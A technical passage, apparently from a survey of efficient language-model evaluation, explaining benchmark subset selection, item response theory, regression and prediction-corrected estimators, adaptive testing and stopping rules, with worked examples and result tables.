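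The method has other limits. As the subset grows towards 100 items, the ranking from the weighted score stops improving, and random selection can do better. Some clusters may be very large, so that a single answer has a big effect on a model's score. Correlations learned from one family of models sometimes failed to carry over to others, and Vivek and colleagues recommend a diverse set of source models. The weighted score also requires the target model's confidence, which is unavailable for many commercial models and hard to define for an essay or code.

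### Item response theory

Item response theory, or IRT, comes from educational testing. It explains right and wrong answers by the ability of the test-taker and the properties of each item. The common two-parameter version gives the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ answers an item correctly as

$$P(y = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of getting it right. The discrimination $a$ determines how quickly that chance rises with ability. The table compares two items with a difficulty of 1.

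| Ability | Discrimination 0.5 | Discrimination 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 62% | 95% |

A model's answer to the item with a discrimination of 3 almost settles whether its ability is above or below 1. The other item gives much weaker evidence, because weak models often get it right and strong ones often miss it.

Abilities and difficulties are not directly observable, so software estimates them together by looking for values that make the right and wrong answers in the response matrix probable. It usually assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution. It also assumes that once a model's ability is known, its answers to different items are independent. Questions made from one template, like those in GSM-Symbolic, clearly violate this second assumption.

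A single ability may be too simple, since one model can be better at mathematics and another at history. In the multidimensional version, each model has several abilities and each item has a weight for every one of them:

$$P(y = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha \cdot \theta - \beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of abilities, $\alpha$ is the list of weights, and a larger $\beta$ makes the item harder for every model. The fitted abilities have no labels, so the evaluator can't assume that one of them is mathematics.

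### tinyBenchmarks

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used IRT both to choose items and to predict the answers to the rest. They first adapted anchor points to right and wrong answers by clustering the columns of the response matrix with k-means. This needs no confidence scores, but with 300 source models each item is a list of 300 numbers, and any quirks of those models affect the clusters. As an alternative, they fitted a multidimensional IRT model and described each item by its estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$, at most 16 numbers. They clustered these descriptions and chose one item per cluster, weighted by cluster size as before.

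After testing the target model on the chosen items, they estimated its abilities from the answers, keeping the item parameters fixed. The IRT model then gives a probability $\hat p_i$ that the target model would get each untested item right. Averaging the known answers and the predictions gives an estimate of the full score:

$$\hat p_{\text{IRT}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i \in S} y_i + \sum_{i \notin S}\hat p_i\right)$$

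If the target model answers 100 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, over 99% of the terms in this average are predictions, so its answers affect the estimate almost entirely through its estimated abilities. If the IRT model describes the target badly, the estimate will be biased, and adding more anchors may not fix the bias.

The weighted average of the anchors' results depends less on the IRT model but is noisier. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore combined the two estimates:

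$$\hat p = \lambda\sum_{i \in S} w_i y_i + (1-\lambda)\,\hat p_{\text{IRT}} $$

The weight $\lambda$ is $b^2/(b^2 + v)$, as in Scales++. The estimate of the bias $b$ is the IRT model's average error on half of the source models after it is fitted to the other half. The estimate of the variance $v$ is the usual variance of a random subset divided by four, on the assumption that anchors have half the standard error of random items. If a single answer has a variance of 0.2 and the IRT bias is two points (0.02), then with 100 items $v$ is 0.0005 and $\lambda$ is 0.0004/0.0009, or 0.44. With 400 items, $\lambda$ rises to 0.76 because the average of the observed answers has less variance.

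The largest test used public results for 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, with three quarters as source models and the rest as targets. With 100 items from MMLU, the combined estimate was off by about two percentage points on average. In a random split, the error stayed within four points for all but one target model, which was extremely weak. When the targets were the newest models, the average error was 1.9 points.

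For a model with 60% accuracy, 100 random items would give an average error of about 3.9 points, and reducing that to two points would take nearly 400. Choosing items by how earlier models answered them therefore substantially reduces the number needed for each target model, but it depends on public results for some 300 source models. Later tests also showed limits to the 2% figure, especially for target models stronger than all the source models.

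Maia Polo and colleagues also tested 40 models specialised in fields such as biology, finance and code. Clusters based directly on right and wrong answers became noticeably less accurate, while those based on IRT were only slightly affected. The researchers expected larger errors for a model that fails simple questions but answers complicated ones, and recommended regularly updating the chosen items with results from newer models.

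### Selection and regression

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) pointed out in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* that all these methods solve a standard statistical problem. Each source model is a data point, each item is a feature, and the full score is the quantity to predict. The evaluator selects a few useful features and then fits a regression.

The matrix at the start of this section shows how regression can reduce errors. Suppose the evaluator can run only items 1 and 4. Item 6's column differs from each of those items' columns in two places, so a clustering method could group it with either. If it groups item 6 with items 4 and 5, both anchors have a weight of 3/6, and the estimates for models A to E are 100%, 100%, 50%, 50% and 0%. The largest errors are 17 points, for B and C. A linear regression fitted to the five known scores instead gives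 58 points for a correct answer to item 1 and 33 for a correct answer to item 4. Its estimates are 92%, 92%, 58%, 58% and 0%, and no error is larger than about eight points.

To select items, Bowyer and colleagues used a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance, or mRMR. It measures how much two quantities reveal about each other by their mutual information:

$$I(X,Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

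This is zero if knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. In the example matrix, using base-2 logarithms, items 1 and 2 share 0.72 bits of information, items 1 and 4 share 0.17, and items 4 and 6 share 0.02.

The method starts with the item that shares the most information with the full score $Y$. It then repeatedly adds the item with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy:

$$g(i) = \frac{I(X_i, Y)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} I(X_i, X_j)}$$

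In the example, items 4, 5 and 6 are the most relevant because they split the models most evenly. If the method starts with item 4, it adds item 6 next rather than item 5, which is just as relevant but repeats item 4 exactly. It then adds item 1, 2 or 3.

Stopping after items 4 and 6 would leave no way to tell model D, which scores 50%, from model E, which scores zero. This weakness is more general, because mRMR favours items of medium difficulty. An item that nearly all the source models get right can't share much information with the score. Bowyer and colleagues found this pattern in real subsets, and the resulting estimates tended to be too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest.

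The second stage is harder than in the example because there are usually more items than source models. A 5% subset of MMLU-Pro has about 600 items, and with 30 source models an ordinary regression could fit all 30 scores perfectly in infinitely many ways. Ridge regression deals with this by penalising large weights:

$$\min_{w_0,\,w}\ \sum_m \Big(y_m - w_0 - \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_{mj}\Big)^2 + \eta\sum_{j \in S} w_j^2$$

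Here $x_{mj}$ is source model $m$'s result on item $j$, $y_m$ is its full score, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bowyer and colleagues chose $\eta$ by leaving out one source model at a time and checking how well a fit to the others predicted its full score.

Kernel ridge regression extends this to combinations of items. The version they preferred predicts the target model's score from its results $x$ as

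$$f(x) = \sum_m c_m\,(x \cdot x_m + 1)^2$$

When answers are scored as right or wrong, $x \cdot x_m$ is the number of subset items that both the target model and source model $m$ got right. Squaring this number lets the regression account for pairs of items, for example when getting two particular items right is a better sign of a strong model than the separate results suggest. The coefficients $c_m$ are fitted to the source models' full scores, again with a penalty.

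With 5% subsets and 30 source models, mRMR with kernel ridge regression had lower errors and better rankings than both Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks. The next table gives results for 10% subsets, again with 30 source models, averaged over seven benchmarks from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The source models covered the whole range of scores, and the rest of the 448 models were the targets.

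| Method | Average estimation gap (points) | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| mRMR with kernel ridge regression | 1.54 | 0.835 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined estimate | 1.85 | 0.796 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with kernel ridge regression | 1.86 | 0.800 |
| Random subset, plain average | 2.80 | 0.770 |
| Anchor Points | 3.77 | 0.744 |

A random subset would need about 27% of the items to match the gap that mRMR achieves with 10%. This is a clear gain if the source results are already public. An evaluator who had to run the 30 source models would need to test about 175 target models before the smaller subset saved as much compute as those runs used, assuming that every model takes the same compute to run.

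The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. tinyBenchmarks uses IRT, which has many parameters to estimate, and its own test had about ten times as many source models. The version of Anchor Points tested here clusters right and wrong answers instead of correlating confidences, and the subsets are much larger than the 1 to 30 items it was designed for. Fitting kernel ridge regression to the items chosen by either older method improved the results, so part of their disadvantage came from how they turned answers into scores.

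For rankings, the choice of items seems to matter more than the regression. In a separate comparison on the same benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues averaged each model's results on the items chosen by mRMR. This gave a τ of 0.825, compared with 0.822 with kernel ridge regression. But the average isn't a good estimate of the full score, because the subset contains too few very easy and very hard items.

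No method was best in every setting. With only 15 source models, mRMR did not reliably identify the informative items, and tinyBenchmarks gave lower errors. On document summaries with continuous scores, mRMR wasn't consistently better than searching through random subsets. Anchor Points did best on 10% and 15% subsets of coding benchmarks in a test that chose items using single attempts, then predicted how often at least one of up to 64 attempts would succeed. mRMR also loses its advantage when the target models are much stronger than the source models.

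### Does IRT fit AI models?

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark results differ too much from the human test results that statisticians developed the standard IRT tools for. A large exam might have thousands of students and a few dozen questions, whereas a benchmark may have a few dozen models and thousands of items. Models' abilities can also have a skewed distribution or fall into separate clusters.

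To see how much this matters, they simulated response matrices under 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. The true abilities and item parameters are known in a simulation, so they could check the estimates. They compared four fitting methods, including variational inference, which tinyBenchmarks uses, and a neural network of the kind that *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) had proposed partly because abilities aren't always normally distributed. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle them but sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item parameters, especially with few models or abilities far from a normal distribution.

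The example matrix shows the problem with using few models. Item 4 perfectly separates models A and B from the other three. A steeper curve always fits these results better, so the item's estimated discrimination grows without limit. One or two more models might have shown that the separation isn't perfect. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the precision of item parameters depends mainly on the number of test-takers, so tens or hundreds of models can give much less precise parameters than a large human sample.

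In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this instability across 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. They split the models in half, fitted IRT to each half, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first fit. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second fit. Adding prior assumptions that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%. In a small sample, the highest discrimination estimates are partly due to chance, so a method that selects items by discrimination will tend to pick items whose estimates are too high.

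Researchers also disagree about whether one ability is enough. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that it never quite is, because several factors always affect performance. But *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that a single ability may suit language models better than people, since the models all learn mainly by predicting internet text. For the safety benchmarks, at least, one ability was clearly too few. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that only looked harmful, so combining both into one ability would hide this tradeoff.

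Bowyer and colleagues usually got the best predictions from tinyBenchmarks when it assumed that models have one ability, although the original method allowed for up to 15. With 30 source models, there may be too little data to estimate more than one, so the result doesn't show that the models have only one.

The best defence of IRT is that an evaluator can use it to predict scores without finding a true scale of ability. In the multidimensional formula, doubling every ability $\theta$ and halving every weight $\alpha$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so different scales can give identical predictions. The evaluator can check those predictions on models left out of the fit, and IRT often does reasonably well. In the table above, its average gap was 1.85 points with 30 source models, even though 30 students would be too few to calibrate a school exam.

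Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide more evidence for this. They chose 25 items for each of three traits and predicted the full scores of models that they hadn't used in the fit. For strictness in refusing requests, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.047 with the chosen items and 0.062 with random ones. For truthfulness it was 0.041 compared with 0.048, and for harm that depends on context it was 0.065 compared with 0.067. Both methods used the same correction to turn subset results into scores, so the difference came from the items. On a combined score for all eight benchmarks, the fixed set of items beat random selection with 10 to 50 items, but random selection did better with more items.

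IRT can also predict badly when answers are scarce. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested it with eight answers per model on each of 18 tasks. IRT's average error was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for averaging the eight answers.

The objection is strongest against claims about the scale, such as that one item is especially discriminating or that one model's ability is twice another's. It is weaker against estimated scores, because the evaluator can measure their errors directly, though those measurements only apply to target models similar to the ones tested. The item parameters may also change with the setting. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated versions of the same benchmarks and found that difficulty carried over between languages better than discrimination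 did. An evaluator who only wants a score can avoid the objection by using regression, which needs no theory of ability but also relies on the target model resembling the source models.

### Predicting whole benchmarks

The same idea can work when each column of the score table is a whole benchmark. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, although only 23% of the cells had a score. Two basic columns described most of the variation. Using results from five benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro, they predicted models' other scores with a median error of 3.93 points, but they had chosen those five using the same collection of scores. An evaluator using this method can skip some benchmarks but still needs a full score on each of the five. Item selection could reduce the number of items to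 run in those five, but it would add its own error to the predictions.

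## Unequal sampling, adaptive testing and corrected estimates

Regressions and IRT models predict a score well only if the target model resembles the source models. An evaluator can depend much less on these predictions by correcting them with the target model's answers on the subset. The subset has to be random, but some items can have a higher chance of selection than others.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

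Suppose a full set has four items, A, B, C and D, and the target model gets only D wrong. The evaluator suspects that D is hard and draws one item with the probabilities in the table.

| Item | Result | Chance of selection | Weighted right answer | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | right | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C | right | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0 |
| D | wrong | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 |

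Without a correction, the average result over many draws would be 40%, although the model's accuracy is 75%. Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias by dividing each result by the item's chance of selection $q_i$ and by the number of items $N$. The weighted right answers then average 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.75. For $n$ independent draws $i_1, \dots, i_n$, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{y_{i_t}}{N q_{i_t}}$$

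The weighted estimate is unbiased because each item's weight cancels its chance of selection. This requires every item to have some chance of selection. If the evaluator could never draw D, the estimated error rate would be 0% however many draws there were, and weighting could not correct it.

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. Drawing item A gives an estimated accuracy of 250%, and the variance of a single-draw estimate is 1.0, compared with 0.19 if all four items are equally likely. If the same draws are used to estimate the error rate, the variance is only 0.04, because the one item the model gets wrong is more likely to be drawn. The evaluator can then subtract the estimated error rate from 100% to estimate the accuracy.

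If the evaluator wrongly thinks that D is easy and gives it a 1% chance, 99 draws in 100 suggest an error rate of 0% and the other suggests 2,500%. The variance is then 33 times that of a uniform draw. A common safeguard is to mix the preferred probabilities $s_i$ with a uniform draw:

$$q_i = \frac{\tau}{N} + (1-\tau)\,s_i$$

*CELEUS* (2026), a method that tests a language model until its score is precise enough, gives every item at least 40% of the chance it would have in a uniform draw, so no item can count more than 2.5 times as much as it would in that draw. In its experiments, leaving out the weights biased the estimates by about one percentage point on two benchmarks and two points on a third, and testing more items did not remove the bias.

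### Correcting predictions with a random subset

Estimating the error rate and subtracting it from 100% amounts to predicting that the model gets everything right, then correcting that prediction. Evaluators usually have better predictions, for example from the source models' results. Let $g_i$ be the predicted result on item $i$. The evaluator averages the predictions over the full set, tests the target model on a random subset, and adds the average prediction error found there:

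$$\hat p = \bar g_U + (\bar y_S - \bar g_S)$$

Here $\bar g_U$ and $\bar g_S$ are the mean predictions on the full set and the subset, and $\bar y_S$ is the model's accuracy on the subset. Suppose the model's accuracy on the subset is 0.72, and the mean predictions are 0.66 on the full set and 0.70 on the subset. The subset predictions were 0.02 too low on average, so the estimate for the full set is 0.66 + 0.02 = 0.68. Equivalently, the subset looks 0.04 easier than the full set, so the estimate is 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68.

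The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as they don't depend on which items the evaluator drew. A predictor that is ten points too high on every item is also ten points too high on the subset, so the error cancels.

This is a special case of augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW, which divides each prediction error by the item's chance $\pi_i$ of being in the subset:

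$$\hat p_{\text{AIPW}} = \bar g_U + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i - g_i}{\pi_i}$$

In a simple random subset, $\pi_i$ is $n/N$ for every item, which turns the last term into the plain average error. Zhang and colleagues write the estimator differently, using the mean prediction $\bar g_R$ on the untested items:

$$\hat p_{\text{AIPW}} = \bar y_S + \frac{1}{1+\frac{n}{N-n}}\,(\bar g_R - \bar g_S)$$

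The fraction equals $(N-n)/N$. Since $\bar g_U = \frac{N-n}{N}\bar g_R + \frac{n}{N}\bar g_S$, the whole correction equals $\bar g_U - \bar g_S$. The estimate is therefore still subset accuracy plus the mean prediction on all items minus the mean prediction on the subset.

Zhang and colleagues fit a separate regression for each target model to predict its result on an item from the source models' results on that item. They fit this regression to the same subset they use for the correction. A predictor usually has smaller errors on the items it was fitted to, so the correction may be too small, although this problem disappears as the subset grows. Cross-fitting avoids the problem by fitting the predictor on one half of the subset, measuring its errors on the other half, and then swapping the halves.

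Statisticians also know the corrected estimate as prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is meant for cases where measurements are expensive but predictions are cheap. For example, experts might grade 200 essays while an AI judge grades all 10,000. A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the predictions count:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar y_S + \lambda\,(\bar g_U - \bar g_S)$$

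Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the plain subset average, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the full correction. If $r$ is the correlation between predictions and results across items, the best $\lambda$ reduces the variance to $1 - r^2$ times that of the plain average. The table gives the number of items needed to match the precision of 100 random items without predictions. The last column assumes that the predictions vary as much as the results, as they would if the predictions were the right and wrong answers of another model with similar accuracy.

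| Correlation | Best $\lambda$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 20 |

Weak predictions thus barely reduce the number of questions needed, and using them at full strength can be worse than ignoring them. Predicting individual answers is often hard even when predicting the average is easy. In the earlier example of a model that gets 90% right in half of the subjects and 70% in the other half, a predictor that uses only the subject has a correlation of 0.25 with whether each answer is correct. When Zhang and colleagues tested AIPW on new models, its gains were reliable but modest.

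### Active testing

Active testing also uses predictions to decide which items to draw. It estimates the target model's average loss, where loss measures how bad each answer is. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This loss is 0.7 when the probability is 50% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

The evaluator uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict the target model's loss on each item before the item is labelled. Suppose the surrogate gives a film review a 90% probability of being positive and the target model gives it 60%. The target's expected log loss is then 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.55. For another review, the surrogate again gives 90% but the target gives 10%, so the expected loss is 2.08. The evaluator draws items in proportion to their expected loss, which makes the second review almost four times as likely to be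 chosen. An expert labels each drawn item, and the evaluator computes its actual loss. If the predicted losses were exactly right, every weighted loss would equal the average loss, and a single draw would be enough.

Since nobody wants to label the same item twice, each draw changes the chances of the next. A method called LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, accounts for this by giving the $m$-th of $M$ draws the weight

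$$v_m = \frac{(M-m) + (N-M)/u_m}{N-m}$$

where $u_m$ is the chosen item's chance at that draw, divided by its chance in a uniform draw from the remaining items. With 100 draws from 1,000 items, the first item has a weight of 0.40 if its chance was three times the uniform one and 1.90 if it was half. All the weights approach 1 as the subset approaches the full set.

Older versions of active testing kept retraining the surrogate as labels arrived, which takes a lot of computation with large models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated it. On four text-classification tasks, with up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error compared with random sampling was 32%. This makes the typical error about 18% smaller, and random sampling would need about 47%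 more labels to match it. Typical reductions in squared error were between 25% and 50%, and the largest reached 80%. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked for a 70-billion-parameter target model.

The standard method needs fewer labels but runs the target model on every item. Berrada and colleagues also tested a version for benchmarks that already have labels, which aims to run the target model on fewer items. This version sampled items according to the surrogate's own loss. It beat random sampling on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

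Active testing did badly in one case, when the larger surrogate guided the test of the larger target model on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels. Of the 136 reviews on which the target model had the highest loss, 67% were mislabelled, and removing all 136 solved the problem. Both models were probably confident of the true answer, so the mislabelled reviews were unlikely to be selected. When one was selected, its large loss was multiplied by a large weight.

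The gains also may not carry over to written answers. Liu and colleagues report that LURE-based methods did no better than random sampling when the target model had to generate an answer of several words or more, which led them to the stratified method described earlier. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds a PPI-style correction to LURE. A cheap labeller supplies an approximate loss for every item, and the method compares the weighted average of these losses on the drawn items with their average on the full set.

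### Updating the predictions after each answer

The target model's first answers can improve both the predictions and the choice of later questions. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) does this with Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), which uses a model much like multidimensional IRT to predict each answer from earlier models' results. Early in the test, FAQ favours the questions that reveal most about the target model's abilities. Later, it draws questions in proportion to $\sqrt{g_i(1-g_i)}$, where $g_i$ is the predicted chance of a right answer. This is Neyman allocation with every question as its own stratum. A question with a 50% predicted chance of a right answer is drawn about five times as often as one with a 99% chance.

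FAQ can draw the same question more than once. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, removed this waste. If $O$ is the set of items already tested and the next item is $i$, drawn with chance $q_i$ from the rest, each round gives the estimate

$$\phi = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j \in O} y_j + \sum_{j \notin O} g_j\right) + \frac{y_i - g_i}{N q_i}$$

Averaged over the possible draws, the last term is the sum of all the remaining prediction errors, divided by $N$. Adding it therefore replaces, on average, every remaining prediction with the true result. This makes each round's estimate unbiased, even though the earlier answers affect the predictions and the sampling probabilities. The average of these estimates over a fixed number of rounds is also unbiased.

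The original FAQ was tested on 2,200 models, using complete results from 2,200 older ones. Its confidence intervals were as narrow as those from uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions, and they contained the true score close to 95% of the time. The strongest alternative method needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions as FAQ.

The comparison with uniform sampling may overstate FAQ's advantage. The published formula for that baseline divides the number of right answers by the planned number of questions, although the actual number varies between draws. For a model that scores 40%, this estimate has about 1.7 times the variance of an ordinary average, so the saving over an ordinary random subset would be closer to threefold. The gain also depends heavily on past results. On a benchmark with no history of its own, where FAQ used information from another benchmark, FAQ was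 at most 1.32 times as efficient as uniform sampling.

In tests on eight datasets, Wu and colleagues found that their newer adaptive method usually beat an earlier one that had to accept or skip items in a fixed order. Compared with plain PPI and uniform sampling, however, the extra adaptation sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

### Adaptive testing with item response theory

Some school exams give harder questions to students who answer well. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this idea to language models. They first fit the two-parameter IRT model to earlier results. After each answer, they estimate the target model's ability and choose the item with the highest Fisher information, which measures how much an answer would narrow that estimate:

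$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

Here $a$ is the item's discrimination and $P$ is the chance of a right answer at the estimated ability. For example, two items with a difficulty of 1 and discriminations of 3 and 0.5 have information of 2.25 and 0.06 for a model with an ability of 1. For a model with an ability of −1, the values are 0.02 and 0.05. The less discriminating item is the better choice for this weaker model, which will almost certainly fail the other one.

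Hofmann and colleagues tested the method, called Fluid Benchmarking, on six models, using 61 to 94 versions of each saved during training. They measured how far apart a model's ranks were on two benchmarks that test the same ability, and how much its score jumped between successive versions, with lower values better on both measures.

| Items | Method | Rank distance | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random, plain average | 20.0 | 29.0 |
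| 10 | Random, IRT ability | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| 10 | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| 100 | Random, plain average | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| 100 | Random, IRT ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| 100 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| 500 | Random, plain average | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| 500 | Random, IRT ability | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| 500 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.3 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, replacing the average with an IRT ability estimate produced most of the improvement in rank, and adaptive selection most of the improvement in stability. On MMLU, the method beat random sampling on both measures with a fiftieth of the items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety benchmarks.

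Fluid Benchmarking reports an estimate of a model's ability, so these results don't show that it can recover a full-set score. An evaluator could convert the ability estimate into a predicted score, but the prediction would depend on the IRT model being right. Inverse-probability weights can't remove that dependence, because at each step one item is certain to be chosen and the others have no chance.

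The method also selects fewer mislabelled questions. Its 100-question MMLU subsets contained 0.01 on average, compared with 0.75 for random subsets, probably because a wrong label makes a question worse at separating strong models from weak ones. Avoiding these questions helps measure ability, but it corrects the benchmark more than it reproduces the original score.

When a target model is stronger than all the source models, the test soon reaches the questions that no source model solved. The IRT model gives all of these questions the same difficulty, so Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting it regularly with newer models.

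### Stopping when the result is clear

An adaptive test can also vary in length. Hofmann and colleagues ended theirs when the standard error of the model's estimated ability fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in a model's training and over 80 midway through.

Stopping rules can make ordinary confidence intervals misleading. A 95% interval misses the true score 5% of the time if the evaluator computes it once. If the evaluator computes it at ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%. An evaluator who stops at the first of these intervals that excludes a release threshold will therefore be wrong about 19% of the time when the true score is at the threshold. Stopping once the interval is narrow enough can also fail. A model with 80% accuracy has an 11% chance of getting its first ten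 items right, and the simplest interval then has a width of zero.

*CELEUS* uses intervals that stay valid however often the evaluator checks them. They are based on e-processes, which work like a series of bets. For every possible score $v$, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against $v$. In a simplified version with random draws from a very large full set, the gambler's money after $t$ answers is

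$$K_t(v) = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\big(1 + b_s\,(y_s - v)\big)$$

where the gambler fixes each bet $b_s$ before seeing the answer. If $v$ is 50% and the bet is 1, a right answer multiplies the money by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. When the true score really is 50%, the gambler gains nothing on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. So the evaluator can rule out any score whose gambler reaches 20 units. Eight right answers in a row give 25.6 units, which rules out 50%. The scores that remain form the interval.

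CELEUS bets in both directions and replaces $y_s$ with a corrected estimate like $\phi$, so it can also use a surrogate and unequal sampling. In a simulation designed to expose the problem, an earlier method that regroups items during the test missed the true value 16.1% of the time at a nominal error rate of 5%, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS. The table gives the median number of labelled items needed for a 95% interval five points wide.

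| Benchmark | Full set | Uniform sampling with e-processes | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 |

The savings of 54% to 62% are relative to another method that allows constant checking. An evaluator who fixes the sample size in advance needs at most about 1,540 random items for an ordinary interval of the same width, whatever the model's accuracy. Constant checking is a poor choice if the only goal is to reach a given precision. Someone who wants to check five times could use 99% intervals, which keep the total chance of error below 5% and need about 73% more items than a single 95% interval.

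CELEUS also runs the target model on the full set to choose items, so it reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of answers the model must generate. Its guarantee covers the interval, but the single estimated score can still be biased when the results determine the stopping point.

### The costs of adapting

An evaluator can run a fixed subset all at once, but in an adaptive test must wait for each answer before choosing the next item. If an agent task takes half an hour, 100 tasks take half an hour in parallel and 50 hours in sequence. Choosing items in batches shortens the wait, but the evaluator then chooses each item without seeing the answers to the others in its batch.

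Adaptive tests also give different models different items. When two models answer the same items, some of the sampling error affects both scores and cancels out of the difference between them. Adaptive tests lose part of this advantage, and Ling and colleagues add that they are harder to reproduce without a complete log of the items chosen.

Early stopping saves the most items when the difference being tested is large. Suppose a model must score above 80% to be released. If its true accuracy is 90%, an ordinary 95% interval is narrow enough to exclude 80% after about 35 random items. If its true accuracy is 81%, this takes about 5,900 items, and a method that allows constant checking needs even more. Comparing two models with nearly equal scores also takes many items, and Ling and colleagues warn that a sequential test may have to run almost the full set.

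## Accuracy of estimated scores on new models

Researchers usually test their methods on target models that resemble the source models. A new model may be stronger than every source model, or come from a family that nobody has evaluated. Estimates that rely on source models can then be much less accurate than the new model's average score on randomly chosen items.

### Eleven methods on 19 benchmarks

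Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on the 19 benchmarks mentioned earlier, using at most 50 items per target model and repeating every experiment 100 times. The benchmarks include GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, five older language tasks and ImageNet, a collection of 50,000 photographs to label. The appendix lists 83 models for six of the benchmarks, although the paper reports at least 84 elsewhere.

They divided the models into sources and targets in two ways. In the first, a random 75% were sources and the rest were targets, so both groups covered the same range of ability. In the second, the weaker half were sources and the top 30% were targets, so every target was stronger than every source. The table gives the average estimation gap in points.

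| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Items and regression weights optimised together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Lasso regression | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
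| Principal component analysis | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Corrected estimate (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Anchor Points, weighted score | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks, IRT only | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

Lasso is a regression that gives most items a weight of zero, so it chooses the items as well as their weights. Principal component analysis fills in the target model's missing results from a few basic columns of the response matrix.

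When the targets resembled the sources, almost every method beat the plain average. Ridge regression on random items reduced the gap from 4.8 points to 2.9, and choosing the best of 10,000 subsets lowered it only to 2.7. When the targets were stronger, the same regression's gap was 13.6 points, about three times the plain average's. Only AIPW still beat the plain average overall, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

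### Why regression fails on stronger models

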